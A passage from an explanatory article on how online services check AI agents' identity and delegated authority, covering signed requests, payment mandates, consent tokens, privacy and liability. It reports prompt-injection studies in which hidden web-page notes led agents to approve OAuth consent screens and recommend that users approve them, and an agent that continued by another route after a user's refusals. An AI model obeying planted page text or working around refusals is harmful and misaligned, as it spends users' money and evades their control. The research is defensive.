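2. The operator adds the platform's issuer name to a signed list.
3. rail.example decides to rely on the registry and stores the registry's public key.
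4. When a statement arrives from an unfamiliar issuer, the railway looks for that issuer in the list, fetches the issuer's keys and checks the signature.
5. The railway applies its own limits, such as a lower maximum price for platforms it has not dealt with before.

If services download the whole list, the registry's operator learns nothing about Dana's trip. But the operator still decides who may do business, so it could charge high fees, delay a competitor's application or remove a platform from 1,000 services within hours. If it listed a fraudulent issuer, all 1,000 might accept that issuer's tokens. rail.example could keep its own list of blocked issuers or require a listing in two registries, but each extra condition brings back some of the work that the registry was meant to save.

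According to McGuinness, nobody has yet written a standard for how services discover which issuers to trust. Administrators who use MCP's extension for employers have to set up each trust relationship by hand. OpenID Federation, an existing specification, can carry some of the information that automatic trust would require.

The OpenID Foundation's FastFed, an earlier attempt to automate such arrangements, did not catch on. It let a company's administrator connect a business application to the company's login system in one procedure. Vendors already had their own setup pages, and consumers had buttons such as "Sign in with Google". McGuinness adds that even a large company connected only a few hundred applications over its lifetime, each once, so manual setup was bearable. Agents may need many new connections within seconds. That makes automation more valuable than it was for FastFed, unless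 a few platforms end up running most agents and services can list those platforms by hand.

### Meeting an unknown client

rail.example can avoid the question of whether to trust agents.example's word about Dana by asking Dana herself. It still needs to know which client, meaning which software, is asking, so that it can put a name on the consent screen and send the code from her approval to the right place. Developers used to register each client by hand, which is impractical when any agent may approach any service.

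Open client registration, formally Dynamic Client Registration, automates the form. The agent platform sends a name and a return address to the authorization server, which stores them and creates a client identifier. If the server accepts registrations from anyone, a fraudster can register under the name of Dana's platform with his own return address. The consent screen would show the familiar name, but the server would send the code to him.

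*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) uses a web address as the client's identifier. The platform publishes a client metadata document at that address with its name, return addresses and other details, and the authorization server fetches the document when it needs it.

| | Open registration | Metadata document |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the identifier | The authorization server | The client's operator |
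| Use at another authorization server | The client registers again | The same identifier works |
| Records at the authorization server | One for every registration | None in advance |
| Evidence behind the client's name | Only what the client entered | Control of a web address |
| Risk for the authorization server | Floods of false registrations | Fetching a page that a stranger chose |

The July 2026 version of MCP favours metadata documents and keeps open registration only for compatibility with older software. WorkOS attributes the change to the fact that, under open registration, a client has to register again when it moves to a different authorization server (second row of the table). Agents often face this situation because one deployment may involve several MCP servers and several authorization servers, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes. A fixed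 identifier also helps with Cross App Access, because the identity provider has to name the client in each grant and the service has to recognise that name. ChatGPT, Claude Code and the code editor VS Code already publish metadata documents, although the specification for these documents was still an Internet-Draft in November 2026.

Metadata documents do not stop every impostor. If an agent runs on Dana's computer, its document may give a return address on that computer, and another program there could use the same identifier and collect the code. A fraudster can also publish a document with the platform's name and logo under a similar web address. The consent screen at rail.example can show the address, but Dana has to know that her platform is agents.example, not agents-login.example.

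## How can ordinary websites and shops check an agent?

A client metadata document helps only if the agent's platform requests a token. An agent that operates a web browser usually doesn't request one. It clicks through rail.example's pages in a browser where Dana has already logged in, and the only credential it sends is the cookie that marks her session as logged in.

Websites have long tried to recognise automated visitors by their network address or by the User-Agent header, a line of text that names the browser. Anyone can copy that text, and Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that addresses are also unreliable, because many agents run on rented machines whose addresses belong to a cloud company. An agent could agree on a secret with each site, but that is impractical for software that might visit any site on the web.

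### Signed web requests

Meunier and Major's proposal is known as Web Bot Auth. The agent signs each request, and the website checks the signature with a public key that it downloads from an address named in the request. The signature follows HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. With times written out for readability, a request from Dana's agent might look like this:

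```
GET /trains/saturday HTTP/1.1
Host: rail.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=Thursday 20:12; expires=Thursday 20:17;
                 keyid="p7Tz...Qe4k"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k2Qx...81Ls=:
```

rail.example handles it as follows:

1. It reads the "Signature-Agent" line and downloads the list of public keys that agents.example publishes at a fixed address, unless it has a recent copy.
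2. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches "keyid".
3. It checks that the signature has not expired and fits the parts of the request listed in "Signature-Input". Here "@authority" means the website's host name, so the signature would fail at bus.example.
4. It records the request under agents.example and applies its own rules, such as a limit on searches per minute.

The railway has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it looked up keys by fingerprint alone, a fraudster could publish a key at his own address, send one request so that the railway stores the key, and then sign requests that name agents.example. The railway would find a matching key and blame agents.example, whose operator could do nothing about it.

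The signature above covers the host name but not the page, the method or the contents of the request. Anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to rail.example until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address, the method and a hash of the contents, but this is optional, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages and hashing the contents would slow down large uploads. A website can ask for a signature that covers more, and rail.example should do so before it accepts an order.

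The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its list, but a website that has saved a copy of the list will accept the key until that copy expires. In Meunier and Major's example, a website may keep the list for a day.

### An address, but no permission

A valid signature does not show who operates the agent, according to Meunier and Major. It gives rail.example only a stable name, as do the self-published keys in Hardt's AAuth proposal. The railway can connect that name to a company if it already knows who runs agents.example.

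The name does help with records. In a browser session, the cookie identifies Dana's account and the signature identifies agents.example, so the railway's log can show both instead of Dana alone. But neither the cookie nor the signature contains her limits. If a thief logged in with Dana's password and used an agent from the same platform, the agent's requests would carry an equally valid signature. Meunier and Major leave user authentication and delegation out of the protocol, and they advise against keys that belong to one person because websites could use them for tracking.

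Signing is also voluntary, so Web Bot Auth lets honest agents identify themselves but does not detect agents that leave their requests unsigned. Such an agent may look exactly like a person using a browser, and a website that refused every unsigned request would turn away its human customers.

The proposal is not yet a standard. Meunier and Major submitted it as individuals in June 2026, intending it only as an informational document. By September it was a draft of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group and was intended to become a standard. The group's charter milestones called for finished specifications by 30 April, according to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, but the September text was still the group's first version, numbered 00.

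Large networks have started supporting these signatures without waiting for the standard. Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare to filter out attacks and unwanted bots, and Cloudflare already verifies the signatures. Akamai and Amazon Web Services, which offer similar filtering, have added support too. A small shop behind one of these networks can use the result without writing its own code to check signatures.

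### Dana's ticket with signed mandates

To sell the ticket, rail.example also needs evidence of what Dana allowed. Payment companies have a strong interest in this evidence because somebody bears the loss when a customer disputes a purchase. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026 (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, so that no single company controls it, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

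AP2 records permission in mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed form, which approves a specific one.

If Dana stays online, she can approve the finished order herself and needs no open mandates. Suppose instead that she wants the agent to watch fares while she is at work. wallet.example, an imaginary company, holds her card details. Following the sequence in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go like this:

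1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from Dana's instructions.
2. A trusted surface shows them to her. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved. Dana approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
3. On Thursday evening the agent finds a ticket for 94 euros. rail.example signs a description of the order, including the price.
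4. The agent computes a hash of that signed order and puts it into a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. It signs both with its own key.
5. It sends the payment mandates to wallet.example, which checks them and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. It sends the token and the checkout mandates to rail.example, which checks the mandates and passes the token to its payment processor, the company that handles its card payments.
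7. The processor checks the token and takes the payment. The processor and the railway each return a signed receipt.

| Mandate | Signer | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Dana, through the trusted surface | Permitted sellers and tickets, quantity, the agent's key, expiry time |
| Open payment | Dana, through the trusted surface | Maximum price, permitted payees, the agent's key, hash of the open checkout mandate |
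| Closed checkout | The agent | The order signed by rail.example and its hash |
| Closed payment | The agent | 94 euros, rail.example as payee, Dana's card, hash of the same order |

The hashes link these documents. If rail.example raised the price to 118 euros after step 4, the order would have a new hash and the agent's mandates would no longer match it. For the same reason, a thief could not attach the payment mandate to a different order.

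Turning Dana's wishes into fields takes some care. The open checkout mandate lists acceptable items by identifier, so the agent has to find suitable trains before she leaves and can't write "a train on Saturday morning". If the railway is unsure whether an order fits, it can require Dana to come back and confirm. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, so 120 euros becomes 12000, but one example in the documentation shows a limit of 100.50. A developer who followed that example's format and wrote 120 would give Dana's agent a limit of 1.20 euros.

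AP2 allows two ways to sign mandates for Dana. Her bank or another issuer can give her a digital credential with a signing key, which she can use with any number of agents. Or agents.example can show her the mandates and sign them with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but it requires shops and wallets to trust every platform that signs for its users.

### What each party checks

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns different checks to different companies, and requires them to run in ordinary code even if a company uses a language model to talk to the agent. For Dana's ticket they would be:

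| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| rail.example | The signatures on the checkout mandates, whether the hash matches its current order, and whether Dana allowed this seller and this ticket |
| wallet.example | The signatures on the payment mandates, and whether the price, payee and card are within her limits |
| Card network, if it takes part | The same payment mandates |
| The railway's payment processor | Whether the payment token is valid for this order |
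| Dana's bank, which issued the card | Whatever it checks for other card payments |

The bank's row is short because AP2 neither defines nor changes how card issuers process a payment, as Aviv and colleagues note. The bank may learn that an agent took part and may receive the payment mandate. It can still ask Dana to confirm the payment in her banking app, as it might for any online purchase, or it can approve the charge without looking at a mandate.

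The 120-euro limit is in the payment mandate, so wallet.example enforces it and rail.example does not have to. This helps keep Dana's maximum price from the seller. However, the payment token may contain the payment mandates, and it passes through the shop on its way to the processor, so a shop that could read the token might learn her limit.

Dana's permission also depends on what the trusted surface shows her. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built a test system and demonstrated an attack on a user who wanted a camera for at most 50 dollars. The seller claimed in its terms that the purchase might need authorization for up to 80 dollars and that the payee would be known only at checkout. The shopping agent had a helper meant to stop such changes, but a software update had loosened its instructions. The user saw a 50-dollar camera with some "headroom"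 and approved. The seller then charged 80 dollars for the same camera, and every signature was valid.

Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state plainly when a mandate names no payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. Those measures would have stopped this purchase. The last one works only if the agent can't alter the user's limit before it reaches the trusted surface.

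### Using a mandate twice

Agents often repeat requests. Suppose rail.example charges Dana's card but its reply gets lost. The agent gets no answer, so it sends the order again. If the railway treats the second copy as a new order, Dana buys two tickets without any attack having taken place.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied this problem in the first version of AP2. The authors work at eBay. They distinguish the reuse of a mandate for the same purchase from its redirection to a different task or merchant, and propose a verifier in front of the shop that adds two checks:

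- Each mandate contains a unique number. The verifier records it on first use and rejects any later request with the same number. It looks up and records the number in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.
- Each mandate contains a hash of its task, agent, merchant and permitted action. The verifier recomputes the hash from the actual request and rejects the request if the two differ.

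In simulations, the two checks stopped different attacks:

| Verifier | Repeated purchase | Redirected mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the single-use check | Rejected | Accepted |
| With the task and merchant check | Accepted | Rejected |
| With both | Rejected | Rejected |

A single-use check can't catch a mandate that someone redirects before its first use, because the mandate's number is still new. Lan and colleagues gave their baseline neither check, on the grounds that AP2 required neither, so it could not have stopped these attacks, and the results follow almost directly from that design. The experiment is more informative about the time and memory the checks need. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, mostly on the signature, and the record of used numbers peaked at about 12 megabytes. A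 shop could handle that, but these figures come from simulated agents and a mock shop, and a record shared between several data centres would probably be slower.

Version 0.2 solves much of the redirection problem by tying every closed mandate to one signed order. It protects less well against an agent that uses one open mandate for two orders. For example, Dana's agent could sign a closed mandate for a 94-euro ticket at 20:14 and another for a 110-euro ticket at 20:15. The two mandates have different hashes and numbers, and each is within her limits, so the checks that Lan and colleagues propose would accept both.

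AP2 forbids this, but makes the agent's software responsible for preventing it. The software must not approve a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Wallets, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Dana therefore has to rely on the agent's software, even though under AP2's threat model any agent could be an attacker. Aviv and colleagues rate the risk of repeated mandate use at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for a group of agents, both below their high-risk threshold of 7.

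wallet.example could close the gap by remembering each open mandate it has accepted and refusing a second payment under it. It has to keep such records anyway if Dana allows repeat purchases, because AP2's budget rule adds each payment to a running total. Still, as with a budget shared between two companies, it can't count payments that go through another wallet.

### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI and Stripe

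Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is closer to Web Bot Auth than to AP2. It puts the agent's identity into signed HTTP headers, and the shop checks the signature to learn whether the visitor is an agent that Visa recognises. Dana signs nothing, so the shop can verify who the agent is but has to trust the agent about what she wants. Eco, a payments company, lists the protocol beside AP2 as a protocol for authorization, which is a generous description.

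Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, and it resembles AP2 much more. It builds a record in layers, as the Legal Context Protocol website describes:

1. The card issuer signs a credential that links Dana to her card and lasts about a year.
2. Dana signs her limits, such as the maximum price and the kind of merchant. If the agent is to act alone, this layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
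3. The agent signs the particular purchase.

When Dana confirms the final price herself, the record stops at the second layer and lasts about 15 minutes. The project's description, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, gives "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99" as an example. An agent that is allowed to choose "a racket and some balls under $300" needs the third layer, which it signs in two parts, one for the payment network and one for the merchant.

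Verifiable Intent differs from AP2 mainly in how the chain starts. It always begins with a signature from the card issuer, so a shop can trace Dana's approval back to her bank. AP2 allows this but also lets the agent platform vouch for her. The two designs may grow closer, because the FIDO Alliance has received both, according to Kaushik, its chief technology officer. Mastercard has published the Verifiable Intent specification and a first working version as open source, and intends it to work with other payment networks too.

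OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes it as a direct connection from the AI product to the shop's checkout and to a single payment system, Stripe's. As launched, the protocol would have Dana approve the order inside ChatGPT. Stripe would then issue a shared payment token limited to one seller, a maximum amount and a limited time. rail.example would charge the token through Stripe, which would refuse any charge above the maximum.

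This method needs fewer parties than AP2 and no mandates. The agent also cannot change the limit once Stripe has issued the token. But the shop receives no statement signed by Dana. If she later denied the purchase, the evidence of her approval would be OpenAI's record of a click.

| Protocol | What gets signed | Signer | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Each web request | The agent | The website or the network in front of it |
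| Trusted Agent Protocol | Web requests to a shop | The agent | The shop or the network in front of it |
| AP2 | The order, the user's limits and the final purchase | The shop, the user or agent platform, and the agent | The shop, wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Verifiable Intent | The link to the card, the user's limits and the final purchase | The card issuer, the user and the agent | The shop and the payment network |
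| Agentic Commerce Protocol | No mandate from the user; a restricted payment token takes its place | Stripe issues the token | Stripe, when the shop charges it |

A shop could use several of these together. For instance, rail.example might accept fare searches from any agent with a Web Bot Auth signature, and ask for mandates only for payments.

### Reserving the money before the purchase

A single-use number stops a second copy of the same order, but not two different orders that together exceed a limit. Preventing that requires a reservation, like the one rail.example makes before it charges Dana's card. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by the company ChainIT, describes a protocol that sets the money aside before anyone can pay. The protocol covers payments by people and agents, whether by card, bank transfer or digital currency.

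Suppose Harbour Foods lets Dana's agent spend 120 euros on a work trip, and the agent sends orders for 94 and 110 euros at the same moment. The protocol would handle them in this order:

1. It computes a hash of each exact transaction, covering the payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details.
2. It checks each transaction against the company's current rules and the authority given to the agent.
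3. It reserves 94 euros for the order it processes first. That leaves 26 euros, so it refuses the other.
4. It issues a credential for the 94-euro order, which works once, for a short time, and only with the key of the agent's current session.
5. At the moment of payment, the software connected to the payment system checks everything again and uses up the credential.

The final check described by Blackburn and colleagues blocks the payment if any of ten conditions fails. For example, the agent must still have authority, the information about revocations must be recent enough, the money must be reserved, the transaction must match its hash, and the credential must be unused. A login session never counts as permission to pay, so an agent can search for and propose purchases without holding a credential that can move money.

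The agent acts alone within its limits. If the payee is new, the account number has changed or the amount is larger, a person must approve that exact transaction with a biometric check. The approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's standing limits.

AP2 relies on the agent to prevent double spending, but this design gives that job to the party that controls the payment. This is better because a confused or hostile agent can't skip the reservation. However, like a gateway, the protocol covers only payments that go through it, so it could not stop an agent that also had Harbour Foods' card number. Reservations also have to end at some point, and if the payment system stops responding halfway through, releasing the 94 euros too soon could allow a double purchase, while holding them too long could block a legitimate one.

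ChainIT sells the identity and payment products that the protocol relies on, although the paper allows compatible software from partners at the payment stage. The paper describes an architecture but does not evaluate it, so it does not show how fast the reservations would be or how they would behave during a failure.

### Actions without a payment

An agent can do much in Dana's account without making a payment, such as canceling her ticket, changing her email address or downloading her travel history. A payment mandate does not apply to these actions, and a Web Bot Auth signature shows only which address the agent's key came from. AP2 describes its authorization method as one that could later extend beyond payments, but it defines mandates only for checkouts and payments.

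Proof's *Delegate Authority*, a product in early access, has a wider range of uses. A person whose identity Proof has verified signs a credential that names an agent and the actions it may take. The online service checks the person's signature, traces their identity credential back to Proof, confirms that the agent is the one named, and checks that the permission covers the requested action. rail.example could use this to let Dana's agent change her seat but not her email address. The site would first have to trust Proof, define those permissions itself, and add the check to every page where an agent could make a change.

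## What can a valid token not tell the service?

Suppose rail.example makes every check it can and all of them pass. Dana may still end up with a ticket she doesn't want. Her permission P-318 allows one ticket for at most 120 euros before Friday at 18:00, and any of these could happen under it:

- While comparing trains, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction. It buys a 110-euro ticket in a stranger's name.
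- Dana decides on Thursday evening to stay at home. She tells nobody, and an hour later the agent buys a ticket for 94 euros.
- Dana clicked "allow" without reading the screen. She thought the agent would only look up fares.

Each time the token is genuine, the right agent holds the key and the price is under the limit. The purchases go wrong at different points:

| Question | Stranger's ticket | Changed mind | Unread screen |
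|---|---|---|---|
| Did Dana grant authority? | Yes | Yes, and she never withdrew it | Yes, with a click |
| Does the purchase fall within the grant? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it serve her purpose? | No | No longer | No |
| Did she understand the grant? | Yes | Yes | No |

rail.example can usually answer the first two questions, provided it trusts the issuer's record of her approval and can test the limits. It can get only indirect evidence on the third. On the fourth, it knows what its consent screen displayed, but not what Dana took in. The railway can learn that she has withdrawn her permission, but no check can detect a change of mind that she keeps to herself.

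Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call the third problem "semantic intent verification" and count it among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. They point out that a credential can establish what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

### Who clicked "approve"?

Even the first question is hard to answer when an agent works in a browser where its user is already logged in. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. According to a two-sentence note on the page, the export was blocked until an access review was cleared, and the reader should choose the default positive option. The link led to a consent screen on another site for giving an outside application access to the user's account, and the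 agents approved it. In a second test, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

Hossen used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and compared two defences:

| | No defence | Written instruction | Check at the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 73 of 73 runs | 7 of 10 | 0 of 70 |
| Agent completed an action the user did ask for | 19 of 19 | 9 of 10 | 73 of 73 |

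Hossen tried the written instruction only on Haiku. Under it, only the user's task could authorize an approval. For the check at the service, the server held a list of the approvals named in the task, fixed before the agent opened any page, and refused all others. The agents were still fooled and sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs, often more than once.

A record of consent may therefore show only that a click came from Dana's session. Sending the approval request to her phone, which the agent can't reach, helps, but a misled agent can also mislead its user. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service blocked a consent attack, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would approve it herself, so the railway should tell Dana directly what it refused rather than rely on the agent to do it.

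Hossen ran the test service and gave it the list directly. A real service would need a trustworthy way to receive the list and to recognise that an agent is controlling the session. The attack's success also depends on wording. On a different version of the pages, a less direct note in small print worked on Haiku in 4 of 10 runs, while the original note worked in all 10.

### Tokens for a single task

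*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much a narrow token helps once an agent has been misled. Five small models read hostile text while working through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The test software then sent each model's next request to the service several times, once with a broad token and then with narrow tokens limited to the task. Harmful requests succeeded in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad token, depending on the model, and in none with the narrow tokens.

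The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hagverdiyev wrote the limits by hand and counted a request as harmful only if it fell outside them. The experiment does show that narrow limits need not block or slow permitted requests. The service refused none of them, and a typical request took about 2 milliseconds with either a broad or a limited token. Consulting a separate policy program raised this to between 14 and 24 milliseconds.

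None of this would stop the stranger's ticket, because it is within Dana's limits. Naming the passenger in the permission would stop it, and the permission could also name the destination and the day. But each added limit makes the consent screen longer and may block a ticket Dana would have wanted, such as one for a late Friday train when Saturday's trains are full.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose that the service work out the limits itself from the user's own words. They call the system PAuth. For Dana it would work like this:

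1. She reviews and signs a description of the task, such as "Buy one ticket to Lyon for Dana on Saturday morning, for at most 120 euros."
2. rail.example's own language model translates the description into a short program. It reads no web pages, so a hidden instruction on one cannot reach it.
3. Ordinary code works out from that program which order the railway should expect.
4. The railway accepts an order that matches and asks Dana about any other.

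PAuth can also handle amounts that nobody knows in advance. If a user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, Citi signs the balance and Chase checks that the payment is exactly a quarter of it. Sharma and colleagues argue that a fixed limit is a poor substitute, because a user who asks to pay 100 dollars under a 500-dollar limit has not agreed to pay 499.

In tests on 100 tasks, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing the amount or the recipient, and referred them to the user. When the task descriptions contained every detail, all 100 tasks ran without an extra question to the user. With less complete descriptions, 71 did. The other 29 left something open, such as a detail in a file that the agent had not yet read. The translation cost 0.2 to 3.8 US cents per task, which every service involved has to pay.

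The design assumes that the user reads each description carefully and that each description has only one meaning. It would catch the stranger's ticket, but it would not protect Dana if she signed without reading. A request like "Find me a nice weekend away" would also leave so much open that she would have to answer one question after another.

### Stating a purpose

Another proposal, the Internet-Draft *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), attaches the purpose to the token. It describes a "mission", a lasting record of a task that the user approved. The agent submits a goal, the authorization server turns it into specific limits, and Dana approves those limits. Every token for the task then carries the mission's identifier. When she ends the mission, the server issues no more tokens for it, though tokens already issued may work until they expire. If she changed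 her mind about a trip with a dozen bookings, she could stop the renewal of tokens for all of them at once.

The stated purpose doesn't affect what the agent may do, so hostile text can't widen the permission through it. But the service also doesn't check whether a purchase serves that purpose, and McGuinness lists this check among the draft's non-goals. An agent with permission to read secrets and write documents could still copy the secrets into a document.

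The Internet-Draft *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) goes further by having a person or an AI judge each access. The agent describes its plan in ordinary language, and a server that represents the user passes on the plan, the history and a justification for the access. But a misled agent may supply a misleading justification, such as "a ticket for Dana's travelling companion", which would sound reasonable. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between an action that is relevant to a task and one that the user has authorized. A purpose that Dana wrote and signed is better evidence of what she authorized than one the agent composed.

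### Asking Dana again

The railway could show Dana the finished order on her phone, including the stranger's name, and she would probably notice the name if she read the message. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of the 16 AI agent users it studied read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is small, but incident reports suggest a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports and finds that the user's review, or lack of one, contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can hide any code.

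Dana would soon tire of being asked about every step. Of the 100 tasks that Sharma and colleagues used, 44 needed at least three calls to a service and 26 needed at least five. A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the refusals.

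Asking users fewer questions would help. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* reuses earlier answers for similar actions. It let 41.9% of calls through without a new prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to the usual prompts. Reuse suits fare searches better than purchases, because permission to buy one ticket isn't evidence that Dana wants a second. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. For instance, rail.example could sell a refundable ticket without asking, but ask before selling a non-refundable one for a passenger new to Dana's account.

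Confirmation also takes time. If Dana is in a meeting until 17:00, the 94-euro fare may be gone by the time she looks at her phone. The railway could hold the fare for her, but it might lose another sale by doing so.

### Watching for odd purchases

rail.example knows that Dana has always travelled under her own name, so it could flag the stranger's ticket as unusual. The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose agents buy 10,000 tickets a day and hostile text is behind 10 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad purchases and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would raise about 109 alarms, of which 9 would be real. Cancelling all 109 orders would annoy a hundred customers. Asking those customers to confirm would be more reasonable, and would still spare nearly everyone else.

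The railway also sees only its own part of the errand. Zhou and Zhang note that checks based on an agent's history work only for events the monitor can observe, and the railway could not observe the web page that misled Dana's agent. Kolt (2026) doubts more generally that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Both are easier for a purchase that can wait a few minutes than for a payment that is final immediately.

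### What the railway learns about Dana

Several of these remedies reveal more about the user to the service. PAuth has to show the task description to every service that checks it. If Dana signed "Buy a ticket to Lyon so I can look after my sister following her operation", the railway would learn about the operation. Her agent platform should remove such details before she signs.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares what travellers reveal by visiting a few airline websites with what they reveal by instructing an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instruction reveals far more, and no company in the transaction needs all of that information.

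Identifiers can reveal as much as descriptions. McGuinness's mission identifier is the same on every token, so if one mission covered a train ticket and a clinic appointment, the railway and the clinic could match their records. McGuinness accepts this because a shared identifier lets auditors connect everything an agent did to a single approval.

There are two main ways to disclose less. With selective disclosure, Dana's agent presents some fields of a signed credential and withholds the rest, and the service can still verify the signature. With separate identifiers, the railway would know her permission as R-17 and the bus company would know it as B-52, and only the issuer could connect the two. McGuinness leaves such identifiers to future work. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can refuse an action that mixes them. Flanagan writes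 that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

The argument against separate identifiers is that they weaken accountability. A fraudster whom the railway has blocked would look like a new customer to the bus company. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. South and colleagues want agents tied to verified people so that online communities can admit them without allowing mass manipulation.

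An issuer could keep the link between R-17 and B-52 secret and reveal it only in a dispute. This would preserve most of the accountability, but the issuer would know about every trip. It would also add little privacy if both companies already have Dana's name, email address and card number. Disclosing less helps most when a service doesn't need to know who she is, as with a fare search.

### Who pays for the stranger's ticket?

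In agency law, a principal authorizes an agent to deal with third parties. Dana would be the principal here, and the railway would be the third party. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and it can be implied. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a whiskey bar's manager, in charge of the menu, who orders mocktail supplies for January. Apparent authority depends on what the principal led the third party to believe. Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that it requires some action by the principal that would lead a reasonable person to rely on the agent.

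This body of law may not apply to software directly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, requires an agent to be a person with legal capacity, according to the legal presentation *Delegating to Machines*. Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) recommends using agency law as a list of harms to prevent rather than as a set of rules for AI agents. Courts may also treat an agent as a tool. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic Commerce*, a Canadian tribunal did so when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice, calling the chatbot "an interactive component" of the airline's website. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorized its actions. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework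 for autonomous agents.

If a court reasoned by analogy with agency law, a verified token would be useful evidence for the railway. Dana's agent had no actual authority to buy a stranger's ticket. But Dana had approved one ticket for at most 120 euros on the railway's own screen, with no passenger named, so the railway could argue it reasonably believed the order was hers. She might then have to recover the 110 euros from the agent platform or the fraudster. The railway's argument would be weaker if it had ignored an alarm from its own monitor. It would be weaker still if the agent had clicked "approve" itself, as in Hossen's tests, because Dana would then have done nothing to suggest she wanted a ticket except let the agent use her account.

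The same reasoning would probably favour the railway when Dana changes her mind without telling anyone, because it has no reason to doubt her approval. If she had withdrawn her permission at 20:12 and the railway sold the ticket at 20:18 without checking with the authorization server, she could argue that it could easily have found out. Apparent authority also depends on what her click conveyed to the railway, not on what she thought she was allowing when she clicked without reading the screen. She would have a better case if the screen had said "connect your travel assistant" without mentioning that the assistant could spend her money.

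## How many services check agents' authority today, and how well?

In the largest published scan of live MCP servers, about two in five required no credentials. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two indexes of internet-connected machines, for signs of the protocol. They sent the opening message of an MCP connection to each of the 28,715 candidate addresses they found, and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one error.

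| What the server asked for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Some servers don't need a login. rail.example, for instance, could let any agent look up public fares. Zhou and colleagues inspected a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home addresses. The researchers don't say how many servers they inspected, so it is unclear how many of the 3,233 open servers expose anything sensitive.

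### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

To find out how well the OAuth servers worked, Zhou and colleagues logged in with an ordinary MCP client, recorded the traffic and altered parts of it. They could complete this test on only 119 servers:

| Reason for leaving servers out | Left out | Remaining |
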